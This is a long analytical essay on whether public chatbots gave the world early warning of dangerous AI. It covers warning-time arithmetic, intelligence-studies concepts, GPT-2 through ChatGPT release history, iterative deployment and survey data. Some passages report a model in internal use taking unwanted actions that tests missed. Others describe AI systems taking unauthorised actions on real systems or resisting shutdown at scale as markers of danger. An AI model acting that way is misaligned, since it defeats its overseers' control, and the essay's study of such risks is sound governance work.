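# Did Chatbots Give the World Early Warning of Dangerous AI?

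## The claim and how warning time is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things that people need intelligence to do. Since the end of 2022, most people have encountered it through chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in ordinary language. Anyone with an internet connection could try one, then try a newer version a few months later and notice the improvement.

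Some people take the hopeful view that the public and governments saw powerful AI coming years before any AI system could act dangerously on its own, because the progress happened in front of them. Older predictions often described a dangerous system leaving the laboratory without warning. If the hopeful view is right, the world was warned early enough to act. Whether it is right depends on how many years separate the warning from the danger, and on how long people take to believe a warning and governments take to act on it.

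### The systems in question

A *language model* is an AI system that developers first train to predict text and then adjust to follow instructions. In the first stage, the model predicts the next word in passages from an enormous quantity of human writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. After the second stage, the model answers requests instead of only continuing text. A *chatbot* is a language model with a conversational interface.

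*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. The system tries an action and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *RL agent trained from scratch* learns to act through reward alone, typically in games or simulations, without first learning from human text. Developers also apply RL to language models after training them on text, so an observer can infer little from the use of RL alone. The starting point matters more, because a language model already has human language when RL begins.

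A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or instead of releasing it. Outsiders who judge the state of AI by publicly available chatbots are therefore behind by the length of time the best model has been in internal use.

### The claim at full strength, and how it can fail

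*Planning for AGI and beyond*, published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening. It says they can try the systems themselves and put regulation in place while the stakes are still relatively low. OpenAI releases successive models so that it and society can learn and adapt, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. OpenAI earns money from the models it recommends releasing, so its argument should be checked but not dismissed for that reason alone.

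Chatbots' use of ordinary language strengthens the argument because it makes much of what they do *legible*, meaning that a non-specialist can see and judge it without expert help. A minister or a schoolteacher can ask a chatbot about a subject they know well and grade the answer, but they would learn very little from watching a score climb in a simulated game. In its strongest form, the claim is that a great many non-specialists followed the trend at first hand because the leading AI systems used ordinary language and companies let the public use them. On this account, they understood where it was heading years before the danger arrived, and governments used those years to prepare.

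The conclusion depends on four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The first is that the progress was visible, but people may have seen chatbots and missed what was happening in other kinds of system or inside companies. The second is that people understood what they saw, but someone who watches a machine write a decent essay may conclude that AI is a problem for schools. The third is that they understood it early enough to act, and the fourth is that they used the time to prepare. A person who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance. Proof that hundreds of millions of people used chatbots would bear only on the first claim.

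In intelligence studies, Ikani (2025) similarly objects in *Beyond the Binary* to classifying every case of strategic surprise as either a warning success or a warning failure, and proposes a finer typology.

### Two sources of visibility

The claim also conflates two reasons why people could see any warning signs. Language models produce text that people can read, and companies chose to release them, though they could decide not to release future models. When a company deploys a language model internally, only its employees can read what it writes. And if a company sold an RL agent trained from scratch, a lay customer would still struggle to say what its successor might do.

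In 2019 OpenAI at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it worried about misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this as outsized caution that made sense when the company expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. It contrasts that approach with iterative deployment, which suits continuous progress. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he holds that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the iterative philosophy. In both accounts, a few people at one company decided what the public would see and when.

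The way AI systems work can also change. In a comment on the essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, one reader doubted that AI agents would keep working through steps that people can follow, and expected developers to rely more on end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments. If that reader is right, a system may converse like any chatbot while its users have no idea how it works. Language models are therefore easier to understand than game-playing agents, but how much easier depends on how developers train them.

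### Why a visible signal is not yet a warning

Intelligence services distinguish two kinds of warning. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, describes *tactical warning* as notice of a specific incident, including when, where and how an adversary will strike. *Strategic warning* is notice that the level or character of a danger has changed, given well before there are signs of any particular incident, so that officials can reconsider how prepared they are. He compares them to a householder who cannot know which night a burglar will come but can fit better locks. The householder has to pay for the locks without being sure that any burglar exists, and may be ridiculed by the family for buying them.

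Chatbots could supply strategic warning at best, because nobody learns from talking to one which network an AI agent will break into, or when.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic study of how warning goes wrong. Wohlstetter sought to explain why the United States was unprepared when Japan attacked in December 1941, even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes and had a great many indications of danger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*, she concluded that officials could not pick out the *signals*, such as decoded cables and ship movements, from the *noise*, the mass of conflicting or erroneous information that reached them in the same weeks. It is obvious which reports mattered only after the event. People who tried early chatbots faced a similar mix of startling answers, absurd mistakes and a good deal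 of marketing, and only some of it bore on whether AI would become dangerous.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, and SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints parts of it. Schelling called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" and wrote that people tend not to respond to a crisis until they are sure it is one, when it is usually too late.

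Cynthia Grabo, a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, took the point further in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). She describes warning as a judgement about what will probably happen, rather than something a government has or lacks. No one can confirm the judgement until it is too late, so somebody has to be persuaded of it. Her axiom is that warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. She compares the analyst's evidence to testimony in court, where a mass of it may fail to convince a jury and a few facts may be enough. A survey of the warning literature by National Intelligence University (2024) also has a separate heading for the imperative to convince or persuade.

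Grabo allows one kind of exception, and the hopeful account of chatbots depends on it. She writes that in the last week of August 1939, a man in the street who had read the newspapers was probably as qualified as a head of state to judge that war was imminent. Everybody had warning without needing an analyst, though the war still came. The claim about chatbots amounts to saying that AI's arrival resembled August 1939 more than December 1941. That may be right, but Grabo thinks cases like August 1939 are rare. She also found that the most nearly correct judgements in crises often came from a minority, while the majority in every agency was wrong. Wide exposure to the facts is therefore poor evidence that most people have interpreted them correctly.

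Officials may also believe a warning and still not do enough about it. Davis reads the public record before the attacks of 11 September 2001 as showing that intelligence agencies gave strategic warning and that officials received and believed it. Commensurate protective measures did not follow. He reports that some observers call this "inconvenient warning", meaning that top officials accepted the threat at one level but were unwilling to face the political and economic consequences of acting on it.

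### The formula

Four quantities turn all this into arithmetic. *Warning time*, W, is the interval from the date a capability trend became legible to the date dangerous autonomy appeared. *Recognition delay*, R, is the time between a signal being visible and its being believed by those who must act. *Response time*, P, is what institutions need, once convinced, to put an effective measure in force. The *margin*, M, is what remains:

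M = W − R − P

For example, suppose forecasters correctly predict a flood in a river town 48 hours ahead, officials take 20 hours to believe the forecast, and a full evacuation takes 36 hours. Then M = 48 − 20 − 36 = −8, so the water arrives eight hours before the last residents can leave. The town could break even with the same forecast if officials believed it within 12 hours or the evacuation took 28 hours. With no change to either, it would need the forecast 56 hours ahead.

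A negative margin means that the warning came too late to complete a particular measure, though it may still have helped. If people leave at a steady rate, about 78% of the town is out when the water arrives. There may also be time for a smaller measure when there isn't time for a larger one. *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) advises people with a long lead time to drive away and people with a short one to walk to higher ground or climb to an upper floor. The margin for an AI treaty will likewise differ from the margin for a company rule, so a figure for M is meaningful only if the measure is specified.

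Flood engineers use nearly the same subtraction. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540* (1996) starts with the maximum potential warning time, which runs from the start of the storm to the moment the stream reaches flood stage and corresponds to W above. It then subtracts the time spent observing, gathering data, preparing a forecast and spreading the warning. The remainder, which the Corps calls "actual warning time", is the time residents have left to act.

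People still delay after a warning reaches them. Mileti and Sorensen, drawing on decades of disaster research, report that people first react to an alert with denial, then look for confirmation from others. Good messages shorten this delay but never remove it. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expresses a similar hope for AI, arguing that publishing what existing systems can and cannot do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment. In the formula, such information would mainly reduce R.

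Warning time depends on which event is chosen as its start, and choosing an earlier event tends to bring more false alarms. Dotson and Peters (1990), in *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, point out that a town that counted from the first raindrop would have the longest possible warning but would expect a flood every time it rained. Using 29 years of data from a small creek in Nebraska, they tested a rule that sounds the alarm when the flow at an upstream gauge passes 200 cubic feet per second. The rule would have caught all 16 floods, but it would have sounded 45 alarms, of which only 36% were true. In two of the 16 floods the water downstream rose first, which makes the warning time negative. Raising the threshold to about 350 would have made 70% of the alarms true, but it would have cut the share of floods with at least half an hour's notice from 69% to 53%.

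Choosing a start date for AI's warning involves the same trade-off. Counting from the first impressive language model makes W large, but following that rule would also have meant raising the alarm over many technologies that came to little.

A positive margin does not guarantee a response. Grabo's main case is Korea in 1950. US forces first detected Chinese troops there around 26 October, and the massive Chinese offensive began on 26 November, so W was about 31 days. By 15 November an interagency committee in Washington had reached a judgement that Grabo counts as substantial warning. That left 11 days in which a single order could have halted the advance towards the Chinese border, but nobody gave it. One can say that the time went unused, or that R never ended for General MacArthur, the commander whose belief mattered. The second description is more useful because it shows the need to specify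 whose recognition R measures. A public can be convinced long before a legislature is, or the other way round.

### Where the clock stops

W also needs an end date, and there is no agreed one. *Dangerous autonomy* is the ability of an AI system to carry out long, harmful courses of action without human direction. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, warned that further progress could lead to capabilities that pose extreme risk. But such a general warning does not establish which event should mark the end date, and there are at least three candidates.

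- Long unsupervised cyber operations. An AI system works its way into computer networks over many steps, and no person chooses the steps. A human criminal may still have picked the target, so this marker can show great skill with little independence.
- Unauthorised actions on real systems. An AI system does something on live computers, outside any test environment, that nobody with authority over it has permitted. The harm may be trivial.
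- The ability to resist human control at scale. An AI system, probably running as many copies on many machines, can keep operating when the people responsible for it try to shut it down.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* separates tests of whether an AI model has certain dangerous capabilities from tests of whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully. Among these markers, a long cyber operation on a criminal's orders is mainly evidence of capability, while an unauthorised action is evidence about propensity, even when it took no great skill. Resistance at scale would require both capability and propensity.

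Grabo defines an *indicator* as a step that analysts expect and put on a list to watch for, and an *indication* as information that the step is under way. The three markers are indicators. Incidents can date the cyber operations and the unauthorised actions. The power to resist control is harder to date because it is an ability, and only the disaster that the warning was supposed to prevent would demonstrate it conclusively. Two people can therefore agree on every event, and on the day from which to measure warning time, and still disagree by years about how much warning the world had.

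## 2011 to 2022: from predictions of no warning to language models released in stages

In June 2011 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. According to *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky pictured a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In his scenario, a team of programmers combines a few deep insights with published science, works in its basement for a while and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows, in which each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next.

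His main evidence was that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, yet have no science and no part in the economy. He inferred that a modest difference in design can separate a species that dominates the planet from one that doesn't compete. He expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold while everyone else was still below it, and he guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough. Events could then move very fast, because a machine that did what a brain does a million times faster would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

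According to Yudkowsky, Hanson thought that intelligence comes from many small pieces that different groups develop in different places, so nobody gets far ahead. The two men were arguing about who would gain power, but the answer also determines what outsiders can see. An industry that improves piece by piece sells products and publishes results along the way, whereas the public can't see a private prototype. Yudkowsky said the Singularity Institute, his own organisation, planned to keep its most important insights private. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that if transformative AI arrived suddenly, conventional wisdom would still put it thirty years away, and researchers would have had to prepare their safety methods without being able to test them.

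### Why smoke is not an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes a different argument, which would hold even if AI developed in full view. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each student tried to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, saw that the others looked calm too, and so did nothing.

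A fire alarm gets people out of the building, though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. It works because it creates *common knowledge*: everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. (One reader of the essay added that schools drill children to respond to alarms, which suggests that a milestone in AI could serve as an alarm if institutions had rehearsed what to do when it came.)

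Yudkowsky predicted that there would be many signs of AGI but never an alarm, because people can always argue about what an AI achievement means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned that AI had progressed, but also that chess required less general intelligence than many had supposed. He expects this to keep happening, because the first impressive feats that machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

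Yudkowsky didn't think experts would settle the matter. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very distant, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers whose combined forecast for full automation was 121 years away under one wording and 44 years under another. Readers of the essay pointed out that the group that gave the later forecast had also answered questions about particular occupations, which may have led them to give later dates. That weakens his suggestion that the respondents were giving the socially expected answer, but it hardly makes the forecasts look more reliable.

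According to Yudkowsky, leading researchers had in effect published the conditions under which they would believe AGI was near. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, find that their work no longer felt difficult, or be deeply impressed by how clever an AI seemed in conversation. He thought each sign would come too late. He argued that someone who can see how to build AGI is about to build it, and that frontier research always feels difficult because companies don't pay large salaries for easy work. In his view, an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI.

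He was wrong about conversation, or at least events differed from what the essay predicted. Chatbots became impressive to talk to while they still couldn't do most jobs, so this sign appeared earlier than he had allowed for. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has claimed that events refuted the whole prediction. A reader later commented on the essay to ask whether ChatGPT seeming smart meant it was already an AGI.

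Different evidence would refute Yudkowsky's two arguments, though. In the basement picture, warning time, W, is close to zero, so years of steadily improving public chatbots would refute it. In the fire alarm argument, recognition delay, R, lasts almost until the end, however large W is. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the renamed Singularity Institute, quoted that argument's forecast that people who wait for certainty will at best act when it is too late to help much, and on average when it is essentially over. Public chatbots alone cannot refute the fire alarm argument. A rise in public concern cannot refute it either, because Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end", which makes the argument hard to test until the result no longer matters.

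### GPT-2 and the experts who disagreed

GPT-2 was the first language model to make general news because of its possible dangers. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), having trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Fearing misuse, the company published only a smaller version, 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review.

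The press was amazed and worried. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that the reaction among academics who work on language was largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and shouldn't be in the news at all, and some suspected that OpenAI had withheld it to attract attention. Non-specialists were alarmed and the people best placed to judge told them they had no reason to be, which is very close to what the fire alarm essay had predicted about fifteen months earlier.

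OpenAI then released a medium version in May, a large one in August and the full model in November, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the intervals allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said that a worrying finding from a research partner, or malicious use of the model already out, might stop the full release. The model already out was about half the size of the full one.

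OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that the company could not be aware of every threat. Withholding the model had limits because outside researchers reproduced the work, in whole or in part, while OpenAI withheld it.

GPT-2 gave the general public only a weak warning. It could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into non sequiturs or gibberish, and running it took some programming skill. It also caused no visible harm, which made later caution easier to mock.

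### GPT-3 for developers, LaMDA for Google's staff

OpenAI changed how it released its next model, GPT-3. From June 2020, it gave developers and researchers access through an *application programming interface* (API), which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. This meant OpenAI could monitor how customers used the model and cut off their access, which it could not do with a model that people had downloaded.

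OpenAI's experience supports the view that a company learns things from releasing a model that it would not have worked out alone. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how the company had prepared above all for political disinformation. It went on to stop hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output because it expected long misleading articles to be the main threat, but a pilot study found that the caps had little effect on violations.

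But only OpenAI and its customers had this experience. GPT-3 began as a private trial for a small group, and so did InstructGPT, a series of models that OpenAI trained further to follow users' intentions. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. By March 2022 OpenAI had dropped the waiting list, and anybody in a supported country could sign up. The same document called first-hand use of the best systems invaluable for understanding them. OpenAI therefore can't be accused of hiding InstructGPT, but few people outside the industry tried it.

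Google gave the public even less access to its best-known chatbot, LaMDA, a language model built for conversation that it announced in May 2021 and kept for internal use. In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, believed it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and later fired him. Millions of people thus heard about a fluent chatbot that they could not try. The press argued mostly about whether LaMDA had feelings, which a transcript could not settle, and much less about how quickly such systems were improving. People learned less from Lemoine's claim than they would have from using LaMDA, and those who found the claim absurd could easily dismiss LaMDA's fluency too.

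### Ten months with little notice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without expecting much. Willison (2023) quotes a press account in which employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. By January it had 100 million users by some estimates, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023).

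Most of the technology behind ChatGPT was not new. In the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, from January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive says that the model for ChatGPT had been in the API for "10 months or something". He had assumed that some developer would build a chatbot with it, and he couldn't explain why the public was so surprised. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), his colleague Jan Leike says that the same basic models had been in the API for almost a year before the launch. John Schulman, also at OpenAI, says that standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw capability. He thought ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that it was fundamentally the same technology but that people reacted to it totally differently.

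These witnesses all worked for one company, and "the same technology" is slightly too strong. OpenAI had added conversational data to the training, and a member of the team says in the same *MIT Technology Review* interview that this had a big positive effect. ChatGPT was also free, and it opened straight into a conversation. The public got all of these changes on the same day, so nobody can say how much each one contributed to the attention ChatGPT received. But if capability alone had caught the public's attention, it should have done so during the ten months when developers already had access to similar models.

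Altman was puzzled that nobody else had built the product OpenAI was waiting for. OpenAI's own rules may be part of the reason, though he didn't mention them. A reader of the interview recalled that the company had long barred developers from most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

A researcher could reasonably say that W began with GPT-2 in February 2019, and a developer that it began with GPT-3 in June 2020. A schoolteacher or member of parliament who had never heard of an API could not see the trend until the end of November 2022, nearly four years after GPT-2.

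### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI explained why it releases models in sequence in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), two months after the product discussed in that interview had become the most talked-about in technology. *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives a fuller version of the argument. Taken together, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can plan for AGI from theory alone. Most expert predictions in the field have been wrong, and the right decisions depend on what path the technology takes.
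2. AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It won't arrive in a single leap.
3. Each system is therefore similar enough to the next that people can learn from the current one how to make its successor safe.
4. Laboratory tests can't supply all the lessons, because models behave in unexpected ways once real people use them for real purposes.
5. Society needs practice too, and it should get that practice while mistakes are still cheap.

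If all five hold, a company that doesn't release its models makes the eventual arrival of AGI more dangerous. OpenAI summarized this in 2025 by saying that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

The experience with GPT-3 is decent evidence for the fourth step. The fifth step matters more for public warning, and it depends on conditions that OpenAI doesn't fully control or hasn't promised to maintain.

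One condition is that capability grows without jumps. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, goes further, listing GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among releases that already felt like breaks with what came before. He worries more that safety measures might work on one model and fail on the next, just when the new model is capable enough for the failure to be serious. OpenAI concedes some of this in its own 2025 text, where it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training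 methods.

How sudden a release felt is weak evidence of how much capability had changed. ChatGPT felt to most people like an enormous leap, but by Schulman's account the raw capability had barely improved. This should worry people who expect the public to adjust gradually, even if they are right that the technology improves continuously, because public awareness can stay flat for years and then jump when someone builds a better interface. Altman had expected policymakers to get a feel for the technology from GPT-3 onwards, but for the most part they didn't.

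Public warning also requires that users see something close to the frontier. The ten months in the API and the case of LaMDA are both reasons not to assume that they do, and in the January 2023 interview Altman said that OpenAI would hold back its technology "for much longer than people would like". Such a delay may have excellent safety reasons, but it means that people who judge AI by the public product are looking at an older model. *Planning for AGI and beyond* tacitly admits that releases are insufficient, because it also asks that major governments have insight into training runs above a certain scale.

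Early warning also depends on the company continuing to release its models, which OpenAI never promised to do. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. In 2025 it described how it might restrict releases. It could give a model only to trusted users, or it could keep the AI private and publish tools and technologies that the AI had developed. In the second case, the public would see a useful new product but have no way to judge the system that invented it. These provisions are sensible for a dangerous model, but they also mean that the public would lose sight of the most advanced AI at about the time when seeing it mattered most.

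Competition could keep companies releasing models for a time. One reader of the Altman interview predicted that market pressure would soon make it hard to release models only when society was ready. Such pressure tends to keep models visible to the public, but it may also expose people to harm before anyone has fixed the problem. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, made the same complaint to Nolan about gradual rollouts.

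Release has another drawback that directly affects W. thezvi describes ChatGPT as a starting gun for massively increased interest and spending on AI. If the money brought dangerous systems closer, the launch that alerted the public also left less time before those systems arrived. OpenAI's 2023 statement listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment. Nobody has shown how large the effect was. A defender of iterative deployment can accept that it exists and still argue that three years with an informed public are better than five without one.

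### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, who was closely involved in the 2019 decision, disputes the 2025 post's account of GPT-2. According to Nolan, Brundage wrote on X that the company's caution was not based on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. He said that the company had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it.

The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage's account. In February, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because of concerns about malicious use, and it called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. It did not give rehearsing for a sudden AGI as a reason. It also released a smaller model that anyone could study. But according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted "staged release" only in May, as a revision of its first position, so Brundage may be making the process sound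 slightly more planned than it was.

The harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was foolish. As thezvi argues, nobody knew in February 2019 what people would do with GPT-2, and the point of releasing in stages is to find out while it's still possible to stop. He thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the company uses it partly to decide when to stop.

Brundage's deeper complaint was that the post put the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, treating those concerns as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He thought a company with this attitude would "just keep shipping" without such evidence. In intelligence terms, it would act on tactical warning and disregard strategic warning. That would defeat the purpose of iterative deployment as OpenAI had described it, because early, weak models can only provide strategic warning.

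### Iterative deployment behind closed doors

In July 2026 OpenAI cited a new case in support of the policy. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had trained to work on its own for very long periods and had given to a limited number of staff. The model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

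That is a fair conclusion for the part of the argument about how developers learn. Testing beforehand had missed something, limited use exposed it, and the company could still switch the model off. It also fits the distinction thezvi had drawn the year before between open and closed iterative deployment, which was that a company has much better options when something goes wrong if it keeps control of a model instead of releasing it openly.

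But in its original policy, OpenAI had promised that people, policymakers and institutions would "personally experience" each stage of progress. In this case, only OpenAI's staff experienced it. Everyone else had to rely on the description the company published several weeks after staff had regained access. Nobody could have discovered the behaviour by talking to a public chatbot.

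## 2022 to 2023: how ChatGPT changed public and official attention

The case for letting the public try new models depends heavily on what happened in the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. A majority of Americans came to feel more worried than hopeful about AI, legislators held hearings on it, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a warning about human extinction. These events clearly came after ChatGPT's launch, but it is harder to show that ChatGPT caused them or that people understood what the warning was about.

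Six months later, VentureBeat (2023) called ChatGPT's launch a low-key surprise. Researchers were gathering in New Orleans the week of the launch for NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, where some expected news of the next large model, GPT-4. Altman described ChatGPT as an early demo and "very much a research release".

Within days of ChatGPT's release, Elon Musk called it "scary good" and wrote that dangerously strong AI was not far off. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, asked it basic questions about information security and found that most of the answers sounded plausible but were wrong. On 10 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it was good enough at some things to create "a misleading impression of greatness". Musk and Narayanan had both noticed something real, but ordinary users had no good way to tell which observation mattered more.

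### What Americans felt, heard and used

The most useful before-and-after evidence comes from the United States. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. In separate surveys, it asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) brings those surveys together.

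| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (November) | 37% | 45% | 18% | not yet launched |
| 2022 (December) | 38% | 46% | 15% | no figure |
| 2023 (July–August) | 52% | 36% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 (August) | 51% | 38% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 (June) | 50% | 38% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 37% | 9% | 44% |

(The months are those of the survey on concern. Pew worded that question differently in 2021 and changed the question about ChatGPT in 2026, so small differences involving those years mean little.)

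Pew ran its 2022 survey from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Technology enthusiasts were already discussing it widely, but public concern had barely moved. Less than eight months later, concern had risen by 14 percentage points, far more than sampling error can explain. The change therefore happened between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's spread to the general public but also the release of GPT-4 and the year's best-known letters and hearings on AI.

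Concern then stopped rising. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so its 52% is indistinguishable from the figures for the previous three years. The public may have reacted once and then stopped paying attention, but the question is too blunt to establish that, since a person who goes from slightly worried to terrified gives the same answer both times. The steady figures are better evidence against the hope that each new release would alarm people whom the previous one had left calm.

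The last column of the table suggests that the public reacted to ChatGPT's arrival mostly without having tried it. In 2023, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 18% had used ChatGPT. Even if every user was among the concerned, at least 34% of adults were concerned without having used it, or about two-thirds of the concerned. A few of them may have tried another chatbot, but most must have formed their view from the news, other people or other kinds of AI.

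First-hand experience of chatbots has since become more common. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about half now use chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults use them daily. About half had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to start using chatbots in the next year. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but are also more likely to expect it to harm society, so familiarity doesn't seem to have reassured them.

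What worries people is less clear. Gottfried and colleagues asked people which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Roughly seven in ten expected it to make their personal information less secure. In June, Pew Research Center found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

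These are sensible worries, but people can have them without believing that an AI system could act dangerously on its own. If recognition means that most Americans felt uneasy about AI, the recognition delay R in the warning-time formula was under nine months. If it means that they expected AI to act dangerously on its own, these surveys can't show how long the delay was.

### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

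OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, dated 22 March, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. The signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. VentureBeat reported that Bengio had called ChatGPT a "wake-up call".

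On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. President Biden dropped in and told them their work had enormous potential and enormous danger.

Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

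Two weeks later, exactly six months after the launch of ChatGPT, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

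Yudkowsky had predicted in his fire alarm essay that people would never be able to worry about AGI without fear of looking foolish. The extinction statement came closer to making that possible than he had expected. A minister who repeated the statement could point out that the people building the technology had signed it.

The Senate hearing also showed how an audience can hear a warning without taking it in. Blumenthal, an influential legislator who was well briefed and plainly alarmed, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered the question about jobs, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, had to tell the committee that he didn't think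 employment was Altman's worst fear.

### What officials said had moved them

Several officials explained at the time why they had become interested in AI, and many of their explanations involved seeing or using a product. A White House official told reporters in May that Biden had experimented with ChatGPT. In October his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, seen AI write bad poetry, and heard cloned voices. Reed added that Biden had found plenty more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain.

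In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who worked on digital legislation published a letter asking for a world summit on powerful AI. They thought some of the claims in the pause letter were alarmist but agreed with its core message that powerful AI was developing fast enough to need significant political attention.

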